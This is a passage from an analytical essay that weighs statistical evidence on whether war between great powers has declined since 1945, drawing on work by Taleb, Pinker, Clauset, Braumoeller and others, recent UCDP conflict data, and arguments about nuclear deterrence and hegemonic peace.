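The average death toll of wars cannot be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed the data to cap deaths at the world's population, and calculated the average that the curve implies under that cap. For rescaled conflicts with more than a million deaths, this average was 6.2 million deaths per conflict, compared with 3.95 million in the actual record. For conflicts above 50 million deaths, it was 2.38 times the recorded average. They argue that the record understates the true mean because a limited sample usually contains too few of the rare, very large conflicts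 that contribute most to it.

The direction of this bias is well established for fat-tailed data, but estimates of its size depend on how well the curve describes wars larger than any that has happened. Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies, for instance, that one conflict in a thousand would kill some 800 million people, and no observation can confirm that part of the curve.

They also measured the time between conflicts. Conflicts with at least 10 million reported deaths came 136 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by about the same number of years, so a few decades without one prove very little. In a separate note, *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb tested whether violence had fallen since the Second World War. He simulated 100,000 sequences of conflicts that began with a spike as large as that war and had no built-in trend. Some fall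 is normal after any spike, and the real fall was less than 0.4 standard deviations from what chance would produce. But his test is very insensitive, since by his own figures the fall would have had to be about five times as steep to be significant at two standard deviations.

Cirillo and Taleb draw two inconsistent conclusions. They write that "we cannot say" whether there has been a structural change in violence, which follows from their evidence. But they also say that there is no trend and that humanity seems as belligerent as ever. Their analysis doesn't support this stronger claim, because it never compared the years after 1945 with those before.

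Mogensen quotes an example by Spagat and Stijn van Weezel in which a test on a whole series misses a real change near its end. A coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads on each of the first 500 flips, but only 0.3 on each of the last 65. On average, it will give about 270 heads in 565 flips, where a fair coin would give 282 or 283. More than a quarter of the time, a fair coin misses its average by at least that much, so a test on all the flips would find nothing wrong. But the last 65 flips would contain about 20 heads instead of 32 or 33, which would happen to a fair coin only about once or twice in a thousand tries. A test on two thousand years of wars could miss a change in 1945 in the same way.

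Spagat also objected that Cirillo and Taleb had refused, as of 2017, to share their data, so nobody could check it. He doubted that any single process could have generated wars from Boudicca's time to the present. Cirillo and Taleb also deny that conflicts centuries and continents apart come from one source, which makes it odd to draw conclusions about 1945 from all of them together.

### Pinker's reply

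In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker answered an essay in which Taleb had called the Long Peace a statistical illusion. He first argued that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, so uncertainty about the future can't make it an illusion.

Pinker argued that luck is a poor explanation for the peace. If the odds of war had not changed, France and Germany would be as likely to fight next year as they were in earlier centuries, and would just have been lucky since 1945. Over the same period, states also nearly stopped conquering territory, shortened military service and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and developed states stopped planning for war with one another. Pinker added that scholars had noticed many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody had invented them afterwards to explain a lucky run.

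This is good evidence about Western Europe but weaker evidence about the United States and the Soviet Union, which planned for war with each other throughout the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence may better explain their restraint.

Pinker also separates the chance of war from the damage that the worst imaginable war would do, and thinks the chance may have fallen while the possible damage rose. Cirillo and Taleb consider it incoherent to say that violence has dropped but that the risk of extreme events may not have, since extreme events almost entirely determine the average. They are right about the expected number of deaths from war, but rivals can go to war less often even if that number does not fall. The frequency of war between rival states is better evidence than expected deaths of whether they can restrain themselves, and so of whether they might keep an agreement on AI.

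### Before and after 1945

Clauset did compare the periods before and after the Second World War, in work he first published in 2018. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it among the deadliest quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. (The Second World War began in 1939, so it belongs to the earlier group.)

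Clauset tested whether chance could produce this difference by simulating histories in which the probability that a war is large never changes. He kept the starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 actual sizes. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long as 1940–2003 with no more than five large wars. Even a burst like that of 1914–39, when ten large wars began, appeared in 11 percent.

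Clauset's figure of 62 percent covers quiet stretches anywhere between 1823 and 2003, not just at the end. If 24 large wars were scattered at random over those 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is only about 10 percent. Clauset's figure is fairer if people noticed the peace first and looked for reasons later, while the 10 percent figure is fairer if they had grounds to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons or the founding of the United Nations. Neither figure is low enough to rule out luck by the usual standard.

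Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last before it would be unusual in his simulations. He extended the simulations past 2003 and assumed that real large wars would keep starting at their slower postwar pace. At that pace, it would take about another 100 years for the real record to have fewer large wars than 95 percent of the simulated ones. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

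He concludes that he can't exclude a change after 1945, but that any change can't have been dramatic. That depends on what counts as dramatic. His projection assumes that the rate of large wars has halved, and even then the test would not detect the change until about 2100. A treaty or institution that prevented half of all large wars would be one of the most successful in history, yet this method could not distinguish its effect from luck for a century and a half.

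Clauset's count also covers all wars between states, not only those between great powers. According to a passage Mogensen quotes, Clauset avoided a narrower count because scholars disagree about which states were great powers and when. His result could therefore hide a change among the great powers. Clauset suggests that peace among the mainly European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the world total stayed about the same. If so, the total would be a poor guide to relations between the United States and China.

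### What follows when a test finds no change

Failing to find a change does not show that there was none. Spagat says that accepting a hypothesis because the data didn't reject it is a well-known statistical fallacy, and he notes that Clauset doesn't commit it. Someone who started from the opposite hypothesis, that the risk of war had been declining since 1945, would fail to reject that too. There have been so few large wars that the data probably won't reject whichever hypothesis a researcher starts with.

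A more informative test is how well each hypothesis predicts what happened. Suppose the yearly chance of a general war fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent after 1945. The probability of eighty years without one would then be 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if nothing had changed. This ratio of a little over three to one is weak evidence for a decline. For wars between any two great powers, a similar fall to a quarter of the 1816–1945 rate would make the record since 1945 about 65 percent likely, compared with 4 percent for no change, a ratio of about fifteen to one. That ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because the fall to a quarter is a guess made after seeing the record, and the 4 percent relies on the same eight wars as before. Even so, the data favour a real decline over pure luck, more strongly for direct war between great powers than for general war.

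One bias works in the other direction. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented anyone from having this discussion. People can study the record only in worlds where no such war happened, so they would see a peaceful past even if the danger had been high.

More years of data will arrive slowly, but there is other evidence besides lists of wars. Spagat compares the Long Peace to a losing sports team that suddenly wins four games in a row. The streak could be luck, but if the team had just hired an admired coach and several good players, it would be foolish to predict its next game from the scores alone. He lists the European Union, the treaties that outlawed aggressive war and the fall in military spending among the changes that could have made war less likely. Researchers can also learn more from the war data by searching for when a change occurred or by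 using other lists of wars. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel examined a database of all conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and found that they began much less often after 1950.

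## What do tests and recent data say about a change in war since 1945?

Several teams have tested the record of wars for a break, and most have found one within about twenty years of 1945. The strength of the evidence depends on which wars they count, how they measure a war's size and when they date the break. Their data end between 2007 and 2011, before fighting rose in the 2020s.

### Searching for a break

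Clauset decided in advance to compare the wars before and after the Second World War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used an algorithm to find the dates of any changes. It cuts the series of wars into segments within which the death tolls are similar, and it applies a penalty for each extra cut because with enough cuts any series would fit perfectly. Most such algorithms detect changes in the average, which one enormous war can distort, so Fagan and colleagues used a version that compares the whole range of sizes and gives extra weight to the largest wars.

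They first tested the method on artificial data. When the data contained no change, the method still found three or more breaks in about 64 percent of trials with one way of setting the penalty, and at least one break in about 45 percent with the other. They therefore put the most trust in dates found with both penalties.

Fagan and colleagues relied mainly on the Correlates of War project, whose list of wars since 1816 is the standard one and also supplied Clauset's data. Using the full list, including civil and colonial wars, they found breaks in 1913 and 1946. When they divided deaths by world population, they also found breaks in 1883 and 1994, but the two penalties no longer gave fully matching results. In a second list, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, the strongest evidence was for a break in 1994, again using deaths per head, with weaker signs of change in the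 1840s and 1930s. Across all their analyses, the breaks fall mainly in the 1830s, between about 1910 and 1950, and around 1994.

The breaks of 1913 and 1946 enclose the two World Wars and are good evidence that those decades were unusually violent, but they don't show that the world after 1946 was more peaceful than the world before 1913. The great powers may have gone back to behaving as they did in the 19th century. The method also ignores the gaps between wars and uses only their order, so it can't detect wars becoming less frequent. The 1994 break is more encouraging. *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), the University of York's summary of the results, describes the last 30 years as more peaceful.

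In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen used the same 95 wars between states and raw death tolls as Clauset but found a change, most likely in 1950. Their model covers wars of every size, while Clauset concentrated on the largest, which are too few to show much. Nygård told Science Norway that the wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it.

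The team is less sure of the date. Its first analysis, described in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), put the clearest break in 1965. Hjort later told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess, but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. That thirty-year range includes the founding of the United Nations, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the building of the large nuclear arsenals, so we can't use the date of the break to tell which of them, if any, made the difference.

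Spagat and colleagues make a historical case for dating the change to 1950. In the Korean War, the North tried to conquer the South with Soviet and Chinese support, and then an American-led force tried to conquer the North. Both attempts failed, with terrible loss of life. They argue that the superpowers learned from this how dangerous it was to change the status quo by force, and that their rivalry became more restrained as a result. Spagat and colleagues don't call this peace, since the same war set off an arms race.

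### Which wars, and per how many people?

In a 2020 study that Mogensen summarises, Spagat and Van Weezel tested whether large wars made up a smaller share of all wars after 1945, or after 1950, than before. They used Gleditsch's list, which includes civil wars, measured each war's size as its death toll divided by world population, and repeated the test for a range of minimum sizes. Most of the results for 1945 pointed towards a decline, but none was significant at the usual 5 percent level. Many of the results for 1950 were significant at that level, and some at the 1 percent level.

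Those five years matter because the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War both began in them. Relative to world population, these wars are among the largest in the data, and moving the break to 1950 shifts them from the peaceful period to the violent one. The result is fragile because it depends on which side of the break these two wars fall. Other teams found a break at about 1950 without choosing the date beforehand, but they studied mostly the same wars, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

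The main results compare as follows:

| Study | Wars | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Between states | Total deaths | No detectable change |
| Nygård and colleagues | Between states | Total deaths | Decline, most likely from 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | All kinds | Total deaths | Breaks in 1913 and 1946 |
| van Weezel | Between states and civil | Total deaths | No convincing decline |
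| van Weezel | Between states and civil | Deaths per head | Likely decline from 1947 |
| Spagat and Van Weezel | Between states and civil | Deaths per head | Not established for 1945, often significant for 1950 |
| Spagat and colleagues | Conventional wars | Number of wars | Far fewer after 1950 |

Dividing war deaths by world population makes a decline easier to find, because the world has more than three times as many people as in 1950. Including civil wars does too, partly because any real change is easier to detect in a larger sample. But the raw size and frequency of wars seem to be better evidence of whether governments have become more restrained, and studies disagree about whether raw size has declined.

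The choice of list can reverse a comparison between the 19th century and the years after 1950. Spagat and colleagues point out that for the 19th century, the Correlates of War list of wars between states includes only those where Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China before 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. On this list, relative to world population, slightly fewer soldiers died in battle each year in the 19th century than after 1950. Spagat and colleagues preferred a newer database, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars with at least 500 battlefield deaths and does not require European recognition. In that database, the 19th-century rate is more than double the rate after 1950.

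Project Mars also provides the strongest statistical result in this debate. From 1800 to 1950, conventional wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be less than one in 10,000. When the rate for 1900–1950 alone is used instead, the probability is about 7 percent, so much of the contrast comes from the many wars of the 19th century.

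The evidence weakens as the wars get larger. For wars above the median size of about 4,200 soldiers killed, the earlier rate predicts 40 wars, but there were 28, a difference that would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. For much larger wars, the test usually finds no significant change, but it would probably miss a real one. Spagat and colleagues calculated that even for wars above the median, the test would have less than an even chance of detecting a true fall of 30 percent. Small and medium-sized conventional wars have therefore almost certainly become rarer, but nobody can confidently say the same about wars that kill millions.

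Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure of fighting. Mogensen cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who found that armies had fewer than two wounded soldiers for each one killed in 1750 and have more than six today. A third of casualties die at a ratio of two to one, and a seventh die at six to one, so equally heavy fighting now produces less than half as many deaths. Fazal still concluded that casualties have fallen. Counts of battle deaths also leave out soldiers who died of disease, which biases the figures in the opposite direction. Spagat and colleagues note that in every war before the Second World War, disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did.

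### Do states fight less often?

A world with more states has more opportunities for war. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, though in most pairs the states are too far apart or too weak to fight each other. Braumoeller therefore measured how often states that could plausibly fight each other did so from 1816 to 2010. Because the number of pairs grew, this measure should make a decline easier to find.

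According to Mogensen, Braumoeller mostly found no decline in war. The rate of conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths rose over most of the two centuries since Napoleon, and apart from the World Wars, it was highest during the Cold War. It dropped when the Cold War ended, the first such fall in nearly two hundred years. For larger conflicts, with at least 100 deaths or 1,000 armed personnel in combat, he found no decline even then, and no sign of a change in 1945.

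In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller said he had wanted Pinker to be right. He tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, at the end of the Cold War. He also complained that Pinker had taken a graph of declining war from an unpublished conference paper in which the other five graphs showed no decline. Braumoeller attributes variations in conflict more to the international orders that states belong to than to human progress.

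Braumoeller's results and those from Project Mars may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Many of the wars on Project Mars's longer list were between an empire and a people that European governments did not recognise as a state. Such wars could have become rare while recognised states went on clashing as often as before. Early records may also omit small clashes between states, which would make the rise in Braumoeller's series look steeper than it was.

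The Cold War result is the most interesting one for AI coordination. States clashed unusually often in those decades, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct war. Whatever prevented one kept conflicts from escalating that far rather than making them rarer, so escalation matters at least as much as how often conflicts start.

### The chance of a catastrophic war

Braumoeller found no significant change over two centuries in how large wars become, whether he measured severity or intensity. When he measured size relative to world population, some of his tests suggested, but only barely, a fall after the Second World War. There have been more small wars by that measure since 1945, but he warned that this doesn't show small wars have become less likely to turn into big ones. He told 80,000 Hours that the extent to which wars can escalate is "really shocking", and that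 scholars had studied how wars start far more than how they grow.

Later work supports his emphasis. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that escalation during the fighting was essential to producing the large wars since 1946. Models that left it out generated too few large wars.

In passages that Mogensen quotes, Braumoeller also uses his results to estimate that each new war has about a 1 percent chance of becoming as deadly as the First World War and a 1 in 200 chance of killing almost twice as many people in battle as the Second. He adds that if wars with more than a thousand battle deaths continue at about one every other year, the chance of such a catastrophe in the next century is nearly 40 percent.

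That last figure doesn't follow from the others. If each war has a probability p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n wars is 1 − (1 − p)^n. One war every other year makes 50 in a century, and 1 − 0.995^50 is about 22 percent. It takes 100 wars, one every year, to reach 39 percent. Braumoeller does use 50 wars elsewhere in the book, where he gives each war a 1 in 350 chance of killing more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle and correctly calculates the chance over a century as 13 percent.

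A 22 percent chance is still very high for a war almost twice as deadly as the Second World War. Clauset's model gives a higher figure, about 35 percent per century. He expects a war at least as large as the Second World War every 161 years, and under his power law a war twice as large should be about 1.4 times as rare. The gap between the two estimates is a fair indication of how uncertain such forecasts are. Both also assume that the risk has not changed, which is the point in dispute. No war in the record has reached the 1 percent threshold, as battle deaths in the Second World War came to about 0.7 percent of the world's population. At today's population, 1 percent would mean more than 80 million battle deaths.

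### The wars of the 2020s

The main source for recent years is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. It counts a conflict as "state-based" if at least one side is a state and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, and as a war if the deaths reach 1,000. Its totals for "organised violence" also include massacres of civilians and fights between non-state groups such as drug cartels.

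Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, the most since 1992. The number of conflicts between states doubled two years in a row and also reached a record. The earlier figures in the table come from *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) and *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025).

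| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based conflicts | 59 | 61 | 65 |
| Conflicts between states | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Wars | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Deaths in organised violence, as first published | 154,000 | almost 160,000 | 244,600 |

For comparison, *Organized violence 1989–2020, with a special emphasis on Syria*, by Pettersson, Davies and colleagues, reported 76,300 deaths for 2019 and 80,100 for 2020. Davies and colleagues' article on 2023 reported 310,000 for 2022, when there were wars in both Ukraine and Ethiopia's Tigray region. UCDP revises its figures as more evidence arrives, sometimes by a lot. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) already gives 187,000 for 2024. According to DW, 1994 and 2021 were the only years since the Cold War that were deadlier than 2025, so researchers must have later lowered the figure for 2022.

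The eight conflicts between states in 2025 differed greatly in scale. Russia's war against Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths that year, while the clashes between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia were much smaller. PRIO links the other four to the fighting that involved Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts six conflicts, up from three in 2024, including one between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two institutes define conflicts between states differently, but both found that the number had doubled.

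Much of the rise in deaths in 2025 came from massacres of civilians. These killed about 76,500 people, most of them in Sudan, which was more than five times as many as in 2024. State-based fighting killed about 153,000, fewer than in 2024, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*, PRIO's annual report. But Rustad also reports that such fighting killed more people from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous twenty years.

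These rankings of deaths go back only to 1989, so they leave out Korea, Vietnam and the Iran-Iraq War. Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) joins UCDP's figures to older ones from PRIO, with a warning that the two sources may have counted deaths somewhat differently. The contrast with the World Wars is clear enough without the older figures. State-based fighting killed about 2 in every 100,000 people in 2025, including civilians, while battle in the Second World War killed about 120 soldiers per 100,000 people each year. The count of conflicts also needs context, because the United Nations had 55 members at the end of 1946 and has 193 now.

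The data do not yet include the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Rustad mentions the war as a continuation of the trend but gives no death toll. The next annual figures are due in June 2027.

### What the new figures change

The new figures count most against the idea of a "New Peace" since the Cold War. Fagan and colleagues date a break to 1994, and Braumoeller dates a drop to about the same time, but both used data that end by 2010. PRIO reports that every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the Cold War. The 1990s and 2000s now look more like a lull than the start of a lasting decline, though a few calmer years could change that impression again.

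The conflicts of 2025 are not strong evidence against the Long Peace, because none was a direct war between great powers. Russia attacked a weaker neighbour, which tests the norm against conquest, and the United States fought much weaker opponents. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but their clash stayed short of a major war.

Clauset's test gives slightly stronger evidence of a decline when the data are extended from 2003 to the end of 2025. The war in Ukraine is far above his threshold for a large war, 26,625 battle deaths, and it appears to be the only war between states begun since 2003 to have passed it. At the pre-1940 rate, three or four large wars would have begun in that time. Adding Ukraine to his list makes six large wars in the 86 years from 1940, after 19 in the previous 117 years. If those 25 wars had started at random times, the chance of six or fewer since 1940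 would be about 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the data up to 2003.

However, this figure is very sensitive to a single additional large war. It would rise to between 7 and 8 percent if the war with Iran also turned out to be large. Spagat and colleagues found that the decline in the largest quarter of conventional wars is similarly sensitive. They estimated that four such wars between 2012 and 2031 would make the decline statistically insignificant, and they counted Ukraine as the first.

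A few years of data are almost no use for estimating the risk of a war on the scale of the Second World War. Under Clauset's model, the chance of one beginning in any four-year period is about 2.5 percent. If the true risk were a quarter of that, the chance would be about 0.6 percent. Four years without such a war are almost certain in both cases, so they barely help us choose between the two.

More frequent wars can still raise the risk of a huge one, even if nothing else has changed. With Braumoeller's 1 in 200 chance per war, going from 50 wars a century to 100 raises the chance of a catastrophe from 22 to 39 percent. The jump from two to eight conflicts between states can't be plugged directly into this calculation, because most of the eight killed far fewer than a thousand people and two years is too short a period to estimate a rate per century. The jump does mean that states now have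 more crises to keep from escalating. We can't tell from the counts alone whether fear of retaliation or something more cooperative has kept the great powers out of war with each other so far.

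## How much of the peace rests on threats of force?

No government stands above the great powers, but threats of force can keep the peace without one. Two rivals can deter each other, a dominant country can protect and restrain its allies, and states can form blocs that keep order among their members. These explanations predict peace in different places, so looking at where peace has held gives us some evidence for judging between them.

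### Nuclear deterrence

For most of history, a country that defeated its enemy's army had little more to fear from that enemy. Nuclear missiles changed this, as long as enough of them would survive a surprise attack for the victim to strike back. Strategists call the surviving weapons a second-strike force. Submarines are the best example, because an attacker can't reliably find all of them at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them. The remaining 50 could destroy the attacker's largest cities, which would make its military victory worthless.

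The political scientist Kenneth Waltz considered nuclear deterrence the main cause of peace between the great powers. E-International Relations quotes him as saying that a state in a conventional world is unsure whether it will win or lose, while a state in a nuclear world is unsure whether it will survive. He also remarked, as quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, that "not much is required to deter". This is because an attack is worth making only if its gain G is greater than q × L, where q is the probability of retaliation and L is the loss retaliation would cause. When L is a thousand times G, any chance of retaliation above 0.1 percent is enough to deter.

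Gaddis thought nuclear weapons explained only part of the peace. According to another essay on E-International Relations, he thought they made it hard for Soviet and American leaders to feel the optimism that usually comes before a war. He also credited reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would have avoided war with each other even without nuclear weapons. He gave four reasons. Both superpowers remembered the Second World War, and both were fairly content with what they had won in it. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Leaders on both sides believed that a small war could easily grow into a ruinous one. Critics usually reply that only the bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Mueller answered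 that overrunning Europe would not have ended the war, because the United States could have mobilised beyond Soviet reach, as it did after 1941. Stalin knew what American industry could do, since it had supplied him with 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots.

Mueller's argument, like Pinker's about conventional war, still relies largely on fear. Contentment is the one cause on Mueller's list that has little to do with force, and it may matter a great deal. He argued that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second because Germany, Italy and Japan still wanted more territory, even though the countries content with what they had had learned the lesson.

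His account of how the World Wars began also gives his opponents an argument. In 1914 leaders expected a short war, and before 1939 Germany and Japan had won a series of easy successes. Conventional weapons, however destructive, still allowed leaders to hope for a quick win. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* argues that nuclear weapons left no doubt about their effects, and so made clever plans for a quick win less tempting. It adds that nobody can prove what would have happened without them.

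The dates support both sides of the debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 but could not threaten the American mainland with a large force able to survive a first strike until the 1960s. The superpowers therefore avoided a direct war for some fifteen years without the mutual second-strike forces that Waltz's argument requires. American bombs may have deterred the Soviet Union in those years, but something else restrained the United States. The peace also held in the later crises, when both countries had second-strike forces. Nuclear weapons most likely made an existing peace harder to break.

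### Do nuclear-armed rivals fight less?

Statistics have not settled this, because so few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states in a pair have them and rise when only one does. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, noted that earlier work had estimated that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no significant difference. A ratio in the millions is typical of a model fitted to data with almost no wars of the relevant kind, so the first result was weaker than it looked. The second does not rule out a large effect, since the data may be too sparse to show one.

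Pairs of states without nuclear weapons are also a poor comparison group. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, counted 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010 and 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons. On their scale of conflict from 0 to 6, the nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and the others 0.01. This difference doesn't mean that nuclear weapons cause conflict, because most of the other pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about.

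Bailo and Goldsmith therefore built an artificial twin for each of three nuclear rivalries to estimate what would have happened without the bomb. They made each twin by weighting other pairs of states with a history of conflict so that the mixture matched the real pair's record before both states had the bomb. India and Pakistan's twin, for example, was 57 percent Egypt and Israel and 32 percent Greece and Turkey, with most of the rest from Nicaragua and Costa Rica.

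The study tested the "stability–instability paradox", the idea that states fight more small wars once they feel sure that none will turn nuclear. One of the three cases fits. Conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the level of its matched twin after 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear power. Conflict between China and India stayed close to its twin's level after 1988. Conflict between the United States and North Korea was somewhat lower than its twin's after 2006, though there were only four years of data. The study excluded the United States and the Soviet Union because there were too few earlier years to match.

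It also provides little evidence on whether nuclear weapons keep wars small. The scale gives the top score for deaths to any conflict that kills at least 1,000 people on one side in a year. The 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan therefore gets the same death score as their far deadlier war of 1971.

Other studies suggest that nuclear weapons affect how far a crisis goes more than whether one starts. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed ones in military disputes. Some of the violence may have moved into proxy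 wars. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. This fits the Cold War, when the superpowers never fought openly but armed opposite sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan.

India's restraint at Kargil is hard to credit to a single cause. Its forces did not cross the line that divides Kashmir, even though crossing it would have helped them. In accounts that Bailo and Goldsmith compare, India's army chief said the government wanted international support for its case, while the political scientist Sumit Ganguly argued that the real reason was Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020) credits American mediation with much of the calming effect. A norm, a threat or a powerful outsider could each explain the decision, and the surviving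 evidence doesn't let us choose between them.

### A torpedo in 1962

Deterrence works on people who make deliberate choices. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev feared nuclear war and were looking for a way out. On 27 October 1962, the day before they found one, American destroyers trapped a Soviet submarine, B-59, near Cuba. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and they dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the submarine's crew apparently never received the message. They had lost contact with Moscow, their batteries were nearly flat and the heat on board was dangerous.

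Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who was on B-59 rather than one of the three other submarines sent with it, helped calm him, and they surfaced. Other veterans doubted that the captain came so close to firing. Even in the mildest account, exhausted men with a nuclear weapon had to guess whether a war was under way. Fear of retaliation restrained both leaders, but it could not ensure that the captain guessed correctly. If he had fired and sunk an American ship, Kennedy would have faced strong pressure to respond.

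A few such episodes are enough to make a long peace depend on luck. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes the American secretary of state Antony Blinken on why the United States was slow to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. He said that even a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the chance of Russian nuclear use was extremely serious. If ten crises each carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them without it would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. At 15 percent each, it would be about 20 percent.

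This danger is part of how deterrence works, so better engineering would not remove it. Neither superpower could credibly threaten all-out nuclear war over a small piece of territory, since starting one would be suicide. But each could threaten to start a fight that neither might be able to control. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* formalizes the idea in a model where a longer conventional war is more likely to end in an accidental nuclear exchange. The model predicts fewer wars in the nuclear era, but those wars may be more aggressive and decisive, because states want to finish them before an accident happens. This kind of threat deters only if it carries some risk of nuclear war, and that risk builds up from crisis to crisis.

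### American dominance

Italy and West Germany stopped fearing each other even though neither had nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence doesn't explain the change. The theory of hegemonic peace offers an explanation. It holds that one country is so much stronger than the rest that its promise to defend its allies is believable. Enemies then leave the allies alone, the allies have less reason to arm against one another, and the protector can discipline any ally that starts a fight. In 1956, for example, the United States used financial pressure to make Britain give up its invasion of Egypt, and France had to stop as well.

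The theory that American dominance keeps the peace overlaps with nuclear deterrence, because the American promise to defend West Germany was ultimately a promise to risk nuclear war for it, but the two explanations make different predictions. If dominance keeps the peace, attacks should fall on countries without an American guarantee, allies without nuclear weapons should be at peace with each other, and wars should become more common as the American lead shrinks. If nuclear weapons keep the peace, rivals with second-strike forces should avoid war whatever happens to American power, and states without the bomb or a nuclear protector should fight as often as before.

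Some cases support the view that dominance keeps the peace. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, when the United States had no treaty to defend it. Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine but has not invaded a member of NATO, the American-led alliance. But Greece and Turkey, both NATO members since 1952, have clashed so often that Bailo and Goldsmith's method gave them around 30 percent of the weight in all three of its artificial twins. They have not fought a full-scale war since joining, so a shared protector may do more to contain quarrels than to end them.

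American dominance can't explain the most important part of the Long Peace, because the United States never dominated the Soviet Union. It fits the years after 1991 better. The United States had no equal then, and Braumoeller found that conflicts between states became less frequent. Reiter counted no wars between states from 2003 to mid-2020, except arguably between Russia and Ukraine, and wrote that the world had not gone so long without one since before Napoleon. Fighting has increased since then, as China has narrowed the American lead. But much else changed at the end of the Cold War, and the United States itself started the 2003 war in Iraq. A cleaner test would be for the United States to withdraw a security guarantee while everyone's nuclear arsenals stayed the same. If the former allies then began to prepare for war with each other, we would know that the guarantee had mattered.

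### Braumoeller's international orders

American dominance is one example of the international orders that Braumoeller emphasised. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he defined an order as a security regime among several states that includes at least one major power and rests on principles that could in theory apply everywhere. States can negotiate an order, as the great powers of Europe did after defeating Napoleon, or an empire can impose one. In his data for 1815 to 2010, members of the same order start fewer conflicts with each other than members of different orders do. He said states outside any order generally do worst.

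*Hierarchy and war*, an article he wrote with colleagues that was published after his death (Van Beek, Lopate et al.), treats war as a failed bargain. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them and have even odds of winning a war over it. If war would inflict losses worth 20 on the defender, whoever wins, the defender can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so it would give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. The challenger has to guess the size of those losses. If it demands 65 and the losses would be only 10, the defender can expect 40 from fighting but would keep only 35 under the deal, so it fights.

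Members of an order share intelligence, so they make better guesses about what an opponent will accept. The leading power may also help them in a war, which makes them more dangerous to fight. In return, members give the leader military bases, support for its policies or some other tribute.

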